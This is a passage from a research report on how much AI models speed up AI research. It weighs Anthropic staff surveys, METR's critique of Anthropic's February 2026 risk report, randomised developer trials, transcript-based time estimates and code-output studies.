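The March 2026 poll was much larger. Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much output they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with working without any AI model. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

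Anthropic also reported, in the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, a survey of technical staff with a wide spread of answers and a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey with the same geometric mean. Both are almost certainly the March poll. METR describes the system card's survey as a Slack poll of 130 people, the same size as the March poll, and the model and baseline also match. April is when Anthropic published the result.

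The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so answers of 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5. The median and the geometric mean are both about 4, so high and low answers seem to balance proportionally, with roughly one person saying 2 for each person who said 8.

Counting only projects that people would have worked on anyway should exclude side projects that exist only because AI made them easy. Some of the problem remains, because a researcher may do the same project quite differently with AI, running ten versions of an analysis where one would have been enough. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys report uplift on new tasks, which is normally the highest of METR's three measures.

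When the system card appeared, Redwood Research complained that the public knew almost nothing about the question or how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic has since described the question and discussed the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That card also contains a longer survey, which the blogger thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.7. In his reading, most respondents did not expect the model to become a full substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, but they gave it nearly even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks.

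Although staff in the poll reported a fourfold uplift, Anthropic estimates that progress as a whole is less than twice as fast. It thinks doubling progress through this channel would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what staff report, while Redwood Research thinks about 5 would be enough. In the formula from the previous section, with an elasticity of 1, Anthropic's estimate implies a labour weight of only 0.25 to 0.3, around half of Redwood Research's 0.55. Redwood Research also allows that the poll may mostly capture "vibes", in which case a reported 40 could correspond to a much smaller true uplift and the two estimates need not conflict.

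### METR's objections to the February 2026 risk report

The survey of 16 employees was also Anthropic's main evidence for its judgment, in a risk report of February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

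Anthropic's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, rather than how much it sped staff up. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50 per cent. A respondent who put the chance at 1 per cent therefore had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent, so the risk could still have been substantial even if everyone had answered "unlikely".

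Anthropic's wording may also have lowered the answers. The survey's opening line described it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 respondents still gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five but not the other eleven, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said this, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR read summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, but rechecking only the high answers tends to lower the result.

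METR's most general objection was that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. It cited its early 2025 experiment, in which developers overestimated that effect by 40 percentage points on average. This objection applies equally to questions about uplift and replacement. It is also METR's only objection that gives a reason to think staff overstate AI's effect, since the framing and the selective follow-up would have biased the results the other way.

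METR added that progress could speed up enormously even if AI replaced no researchers, for example if AI carried out all the research while people only chose its direction. Asking staff about uplift is therefore more useful than asking about replacement, provided they can answer. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and letting respondents enter any percentage. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but required no redactions.

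Anthropic asked about replacement again for Mythos Preview, with 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions. The weaknesses staff listed included managing ambiguous work for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking results. Most of these matter less when a person supervises the model closely, so the same staff can report a large uplift and still think the model is far from replacing a junior colleague.

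### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran a larger survey of its own between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. One question asked about speed, and three asked about value in different ways:

- how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
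- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answer on speed was 3. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 depending on the wording, even though METR had designed these questions to agree. The first and last value questions gave different results but should match, because someone who needs two months to do a month's work would deliver about half the value in one month. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people are harder to coordinate than one, but the data did not clearly show this.

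If Anthropic's staff answered in terms of speed, and if speed exceeds value by as much for them as for METR's respondents, their fourfold uplift would be a 1.9- to 2.7-fold uplift in value. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups do different work with different models, and Anthropic considered only projects people would have done anyway, which should already have removed part of the gap.

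METR also tested the answers by asking what people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median respondent named 29 per cent of salary. That seems to fit a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because some people offered more than their whole wage, METR had to estimate salaries with the help of an AI model, and most of the benefit of higher productivity goes to employers rather than workers. METR would like to repeat the exercise and actually take the tools away from some participants.

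METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see public work that two of them had produced with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions that did not fit what METR believed AI agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It could not judge the remaining two. The sample is tiny, and METR chose these people for their extreme answers, so the exercise is weak evidence about the median respondent.

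METR wants to ask staff at the major AI companies the same questions, which would allow a proper comparison between the companies. None of the earlier surveys METR names took place at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that labs have released a lot of useful data during 2026 on AI's contribution to research, but could release much more.

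### Sources of bias

Estimates of uplift rest on a vague baseline, because people have to imagine working without AI, and this gets harder the longer they have worked with it. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. METR's respondents had programmed for 12 years on average and used AI for 19 months of that, so most had plenty of unassisted work to remember, but memories of how long things took are unreliable. Respondents may also picture losing the tools tomorrow, which would slow them down more than never having had them.

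Staff may overestimate how much AI speeds them up because striking successes are easier to remember than ordinary days. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which the company says would normally have taken two to three days. For eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times as fast. But under Amdahl's law, someone who does a fifth of their work ten times as fast, and the rest no faster, is only 1.22 times as fast overall. The time spent checking and correcting AI output is also easier to forget. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview wrote an interactive tutorial and the user caught four factual errors. A "triple-check" at the user's request found four more. Someone who remembers getting a tutorial in an afternoon may not subtract the time spent checking it.

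First impressions also tend to be too generous. During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had thought, such as reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had missed.

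Staff can report a large speed-up by counting work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting this as one month's output gives an uplift of at least 48, but no manager would have assigned an engineer to the job for four years. METR gives a milder example, in which a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI did nothing for the other 36 hours, the speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. That is close to Anthropic's median, although the website may hardly matter. METR expected more cases like this and was surprised that its survey did not show a larger gap between speed and value.

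Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took its survey, although METR paid most participants. People who finish such a survey may have thought more about AI than others or hold unusual views on it. A Slack poll has a similar problem, since anyone who finds the subject dull can ignore it. METR also found that people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. This correlation does not prove that heavy users exaggerate, because people who gain more from AI have good reason to use it more.

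Anthropic's staff were rating their own company's product, which gives them a motive to answer high. METR doesn't sell an AI model, and its staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in its survey. METR weakly favours a different explanation, that its staff know about its earlier findings on overestimation and correct for them. They may also overcorrect, or do work that suits AI less. A frontier company also has reasons to prefer a low answer, because evidence that AI is dramatically speeding up research would trigger stricter safety obligations. The framing that METR criticised in the risk report's survey fits the motive for a low answer better. Which motive is stronger probably depends on whether staff think the question is about the product or about a safety threshold.

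**Averages pulled up by a few high answers.** With 16 respondents, one person who reports a gain of 700 per cent adds 44 points to the mean. Without that answer, the mean for Opus 4.6 would fall from 152 per cent to about 115. A few extreme answers cannot account for the fourfold figure in the March poll, because it is a median, and the geometric mean also gives less weight to extremes. Such answers do affect comparisons between surveys. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, reported uplift doubled if one compares medians, but it rose by only 59 per cent if one compares the earlier survey's mean with the later geometric mean of 4.

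METR acknowledges that a laboratory's speedup is not the average of its employees' speedups, whichever kind of average is used. If AI makes half the staff eight times as productive but does nothing for the people whose decisions everyone else is waiting for, the laboratory may gain very little.

### Lower estimates

Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition, and because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still finds the overall claim plausible, and says that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

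Redwood Research thinks the true figure is much lower. Its impression is that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who know both the laboratory and the definitions. In April 2026, Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for all research labour, and the AI Futures Project cites a private estimate of 1.7 from him. He had low confidence in the earlier number, so the difference means little. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, an uplift of 1.7 gives a progress multiplier of 1.3.

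Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding alone is 2, half of what Anthropic's staff reported for their work in general. But he took both the Anthropic survey and Greenblatt's private estimate into account, so his figure is not independent of Greenblatt's.

A better survey might settle some of this disagreement, but METR and Redwood Research would ask different people. METR would ask managers or staff who study productivity, because they are used to judging what a tool is worth to a team. Redwood would ask employees who fully understand the different notions of uplift and are interested in forecasting, and it cares less about whether they represent the whole staff. Redwood's approach would reduce confusion over definitions, but it would also favour people who already hold views on how fast AI research is accelerating, and their answers might reflect those views as much as their work.

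### Does a steady bias leave the trend intact?

Forecasters care about how fast uplift is growing as well as its present level. According to the AI Futures Project, the uplift that Anthropic's staff report rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group tracks the gain from AI, defined as uplift minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference. The gain rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group concedes that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that unless the exaggeration has grown significantly, the gain has still doubled more than three times in less than a year.

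The reply works for only one kind of steady exaggeration. The next table applies several kinds to the same reported figures.

| Assumption about the answers | True uplift at the start | True uplift at the end | Growth of uplift minus one | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.25 | 4 | 12-fold | 2.0 months |
| Every answer 1.2 times too high | 1.04 | 3.33 | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
| Every answer 0.2 too high | 1.05 | 3.8 | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
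| Every gain reported at twice its true size | 1.125 | 2.5 | 12-fold | 2.0 months |
| Accurate at the start, 1.7 at the end | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.8-fold | 4.7 months |

The trend is accurate only if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time. If they instead inflate the whole answer by a constant factor b, the true gain grew by a factor of (4 − b) / (1.25 − b), which rises steeply as b approaches 1.25. At b = 1.25 the starting gain is zero, so the growth factor is undefined. The same formula applies if people add a constant b − 1 to every answer.

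Steady exaggeration of this kind would mean that the true gain grew faster than the surveys show. That isn't much reason for alarm, because it mainly reflects how sensitive the low early answers are to error. If staff overstate their speedup by 25 per cent, an answer of 1.25 means no gain at all, while an answer of 4 still means a speedup of 3.2. Errors of that size in early answers are quite possible. METR's respondents recalled an uplift of about 1.3 for March 2025, which is close to what developers in METR's experiment believed they had gained when they had no measurable gain.

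Exaggeration could also have grown, which would make the true trend slower. If the answers were accurate at the start but the true uplift was 1.7 by the spring of 2026, the gain grew less than threefold and took nearly five months to double. Several of the biases above plausibly get worse as AI improves. Agents that work alone for hours make far more projects practical to try, which widens the gap between speed and value, and staff who have stopped writing code lose their sense of how long it takes.

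Anthropic also polled different groups, 16 people about Opus 4.6 and 130 about Mythos Preview, which may explain some of the jump between the two results. METR's survey avoids this by asking the same people about different dates in the same words. Their median value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so the gain rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and they may recall their past gains in a way that makes a tidy story. They expected 2.5 for March 2027, which would mean the gain was growing much more slowly. METR wants to survey them again at that date and compare their forecast with what they report.

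## Measuring the speed-up on real tasks and in code output

People are poor judges of their own speed, so researchers have also timed developers with and without AI and counted the code they produce. The results range from tasks taking 19 per cent longer with AI to a seventeenfold increase in lines of code. Much of that range comes from what the researchers measured, and none of the figures is a progress multiplier.

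### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years.

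Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

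| | Change in time per task with AI | The same figure as a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers were slower with AI, and after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. Their predicted and actual task times had a correlation of about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

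Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They were also over-optimistic about AI, which presumably led them to use it where it did not help. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, or doing nothing visible on screen.

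The trial is small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The tasks in the AI group also happened to be somewhat harder. The raw averages differ by 34 per cent, and the 19 per cent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty. Becker and colleagues say AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

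An advantage of this design over almost everything else in this section is that the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the number of tasks. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish their tasks, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain.

### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

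METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can work through a whole task. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, a speed-up of about 1.2. The new ones took 4 per cent less, a speed-up of 1.04. The confidence intervals for the speed-up run from 0.92 to 1.6 for the returning developers and from 0.92 to 1.18 for the new ones, so both include 1, meaning no effect.

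METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

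An experiment can understate the speed-up if developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 80 hours of ordinary work, which AI speeds up by a factor of 1.2, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. With AI, the ordinary work takes about 67 hours and all the work takes about 69, so the true speed-up is 100/69, or about 1.5. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the experiment measures a speed-up of 1.2.

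Other problems bias the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI will be too low. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, because they worked on other things while an agent ran.

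The first trial had some of these problems too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. He had also left out large, open-ended new work, where he thought AI might have helped more, because it was hard to describe as a neat task. The early-2025 slowdown may therefore apply only to the kinds of tasks developers chose to submit.

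It is unclear how far the true figure exceeds 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias for the average participant. But the missing developers are probably the keenest users of AI, and lab staff are more like them than like the developers who stayed. The held-back tasks also make it less certain that the range is a lower bound. If a developer would never have done the 20-hour task by hand, AI did not save 18 hours on it, and the gain is the value of the finished task.

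### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Researchers can also estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand, which does not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. One language model condensed each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR estimated the time staff spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message.

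Dividing the two gives a time saving of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain because it covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, expecting it to help. The model also assumes a generic engineer, whereas staff usually work on things they are especially quick at. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and most were too high.

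Some of the work would not have been done without AI, including 3.5 of the eight pull requests METR checked for one staff member. (A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for others to review and add to the project.) Those 3.5 accounted for about 47 per cent of the estimated hours the work would have taken by hand. METR also asked several staff members to estimate their own speed-up on a few days' work, and every answer was lower than the model-based figure. People overestimated their speed-up in the randomised trial, but self-estimates are not always the highest measure.

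The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel raises the estimated hours of work without using more of the person's time. METR suspects that the randomised trials missed some of this gain because they timed one task at a time. It also warns that the extra tasks may be less valuable.

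Epoch AI used a similar method on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Epoch AI looked at the pull requests of 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models read each one and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had worked on the change. It then counted the days on which a contributor's total was more than a person could do by hand.

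| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | Share with 12 hours or more of unaided work | Share with 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The headline rise from 2 per cent to 8 per cent in a year has a weak baseline, because the 2 per cent represents only two days out of 101. The rise since the end of 2025 is better evidence. The number of such days rose from about six in the last quarter of 2025 to about 69 in the second quarter of 2026, even though the later quarter was incomplete.

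The trend is also more reliable than the level. The three models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, but for the typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the models' estimates, the share of days above 24 hours in the latest quarter would be 25 per cent instead of 8, and if the models overestimated, it would be below 8. Some of these days may also result from how Epoch AI assigns hours, since it can see when people saved their changes but not when they worked. An engineer who worked on a change for three days and saved it only on the third would appear to have done it all in one day. That could have happened in 2025 as well, so it cannot easily explain the increase.

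Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound on time saved because engineers without AI would not have written the same code. It also notes that a long or complicated change is not necessarily valuable. The study does not give an average speed-up. Nobody recorded how long the contributors worked, and even in the latest quarter, 75% of their days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

### Why the average speed-up misleads

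The speed-up for a whole job is an average of the speed-ups on its tasks, but usually not the plain average. If half of an engineer's work, measured in hours, becomes ten times faster and the other half does not change, the plain average of 10 and 1 is 5.5. But work that used to take 100 hours now takes 55, so by Amdahl's law the engineer is only about 1.8 times as fast.

The plain average of 5.5 is correct only if the faster work fills half of the engineer's week after the speed-up, in which case it is METR's uplift on new tasks. The gain in value lies between 1.8 and 5.5. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1, with equal weights, the engineer keeps dividing the week evenly and the gain is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The same facts can therefore support an estimate of 1.8, 3.2 or 5.5, depending on how the gain is measured.

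METR's transcript analysis contains an example of the same problem. A researcher spends four hours working with Claude Code, which makes that work four times as fast, and four hours in meetings, which are no faster. METR gives the overall speed-up as 2.5, which is correct if coding takes four hours after the speed-up. If coding took four hours before the speed-up, it now takes one, and the overall speed-up is 8/5, or 1.6. A claim that a lab's engineers are four times as fast on half their work could therefore mean either figure, depending on whether the half refers to their time before or after the speed-up.

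### Lines of code, pull requests and releases

A company can compare this year's code output with last year's without estimating how long the work would have taken by hand. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its researchers reported an increase in their output about half as large.

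There are good reasons to think AI caused most of the increase in code. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, started to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. But AI tends to write more code for the same job, as METR's trial showed. If Claude's code at Anthropic were 47 per cent longer than a person's, an eightfold increase in lines would be about a 5.4-fold increase in completed work. This estimate does not account for whether the work was worth doing.

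Pull requests are a somewhat better unit, because each one is supposed to be a meaningful change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

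That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Developers produced about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started, and the gain grew as they used the tools more. The main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect of the calendar rather than of AI. Even with complete records, the estimate ranges from 1.14 to 2.09 depending on the comparison.

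He and colleagues found little sign that engineers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet managers' targets. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones.

Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, because the total tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company coped by reviewing less carefully. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not undo changes more often afterwards, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses problems such as code that is hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month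 between July 2025 and April 2026. At a frontier lab, this usage would take up computing power that could otherwise go to experiments.

Even a real doubling of pull requests can be a much smaller gain in productivity. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends half the day writing documents and half writing pull requests. AI lets the engineer write pull requests twice as fast, and the engineer still divides the day evenly, so output rises from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests. If both are needed, and value is the square root of the product of the two numbers, the engineer produces 41 per cent more value.

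Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at later stages of software development. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They drew the comparison group from the past because so many developers now use AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

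| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In the production function from earlier in this report, with equal weights, unlimited code would then raise the output of the next stage by only 26 per cent. This elasticity applies to software and its reviewers, so it does not settle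 the dispute over labour and compute in AI research.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose overall across the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. But total use of apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

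Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a developer can put one change or fifty into each one. Productivity could therefore rise a good deal while the number of releases stayed the same. This means the 30 per cent is not a corrected version of the 180 per cent. The true gain is probably somewhere between them, but nobody has a measure of software output that would show where.

### From developers to frontier laboratories

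AI probably helps lab staff more than it helped the developers in these studies. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, while researchers at a lab write a lot of new code for experiments that they may run only once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped more with new code than with old code, which suggests that this difference matters. Lab staff also use their company's newest models before anyone else can. Most of them have probably spent more time learning the tools than METR's volunteers had, and heavier users gained more in the study by He and colleagues.

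Laboratories publish several figures on AI's role in their research, but these measure the speed-up only indirectly. Agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran part of the training of a smaller model, Luna. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, said that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol mostly adapted existing settings from its own training, and a single job selected for being impressive cannot show how much faster the average week of research has become.

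OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has evidence closer to everyday research. OpenAI tested whether its models could find and fix 41 real bugs from its own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Sol did meaningfully better than earlier models but still solved only some of them, and OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI thinks better debugging could speed up research dramatically, because a bug can waste an experiment's compute as well as a researcher's time. Estimating a speed-up from this test would also require knowing how much researcher time and compute such bugs use up.

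By a rough conversion, the differences between these studies may matter little for the pace of research. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of research staff's time and the mix of work stays the same. If AI makes coding 1.46 times faster, the main estimate from He and colleagues, Amdahl's law gives a labour uplift of 1.14. If it makes coding 13 times faster, the top of the range in METR's transcripts, the labour uplift is 1.59. With equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 1 between them, the progress multiplier is 1.07 in the first case and 1.26 in the second. If staff can instead replace other work with coding fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1 between the two, the 1.26 rises to 1.67. The share of time spent coding and how easily coding can replace other work therefore matter as much as a ninefold disagreement about coding speed.

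These conversions leave out any improvement in choosing experiments or interpreting results, which none of the developer studies measured. Of the participants in those studies, the 41 contributors in Epoch AI's study are the closest to a group of lab engineers, and they were building a coding product.

A laboratory could run a better experiment than METR can, because it could assign its own employees to work without AI instead of relying on volunteers. METR is considering designs that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks from the study. Such an experiment needs many more people to detect an effect, and it would slow down some highly paid staff. METR has also asked AI companies to apply its transcript method to their own sessions and publish the results, which would cost much less but give only an upper bound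 on coding uplift. To measure the progress multiplier, a laboratory would have to give teams with and without AI the same chips and compare how much their work improved the laboratory's models.

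## Speeding up engineering and speeding up research direction

None of the developer studies measured whether AI helps people choose better experiments. Research consists of execution (writing the code, running the experiment, producing the result) and direction (deciding what to try, which results to trust and when to give up). By 2026 AI was extremely good at execution when somebody else had set the goal. Its record on direction is weaker, and fewer people have tried to measure it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and ranking them.

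Direction matters more to the progress multiplier than its small share of the working week suggests, because choosing better experiments acts like extra compute. A team with enough chips for ten experiments a month finds twice as many improvements if one in five of its ideas works instead of one in ten. Writing code for a hundred more ideas would not help, because the team would not have the chips to test them. For this reason *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test whether AI can pick good research projects, treats research taste as a multiplier on compute. It separates strategic taste (choosing the problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it).

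### Why execution is easier to automate

AI companies teach models to code partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because software can check within minutes whether it passes its tests and how fast it runs. A company can set as many of these tasks as it has chips to run. Models can also learn from the enormous amount of finished code on the internet.

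Decisions about direction rarely come with such a score. If a team spends four months on a new way of filtering data and the next model improves, the improvement also reflects what other teams changed in those months. Nobody sees what the team would have found had it worked on something else. A company also makes far fewer decisions of this size than it runs tests. In some fields, people do not agree on what a good result would be. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of research on AI misalignment, which often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet.

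### Goals that someone else has set

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

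Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed the obvious waste from the code behind an expensive training run, so Anthropic does not train its real models 52 times faster. A person reaches a 4-fold speed-up in a working day or less and might get much further in a month, so the result also does not mean that Claude is 13 times as fast as a person. The test is more useful for comparing models. On the same task, the speed-up that Claude achieved grew 17-fold in eleven months.

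Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The gap to close was between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other.

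Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The people therefore closed more of the gap per hour than the agents did, although the last part of a gap is usually the hardest. Each agent hour cost only about $22 in compute, so a lab could accept much slower work. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could try an idea, look at the score and keep whatever raised it.

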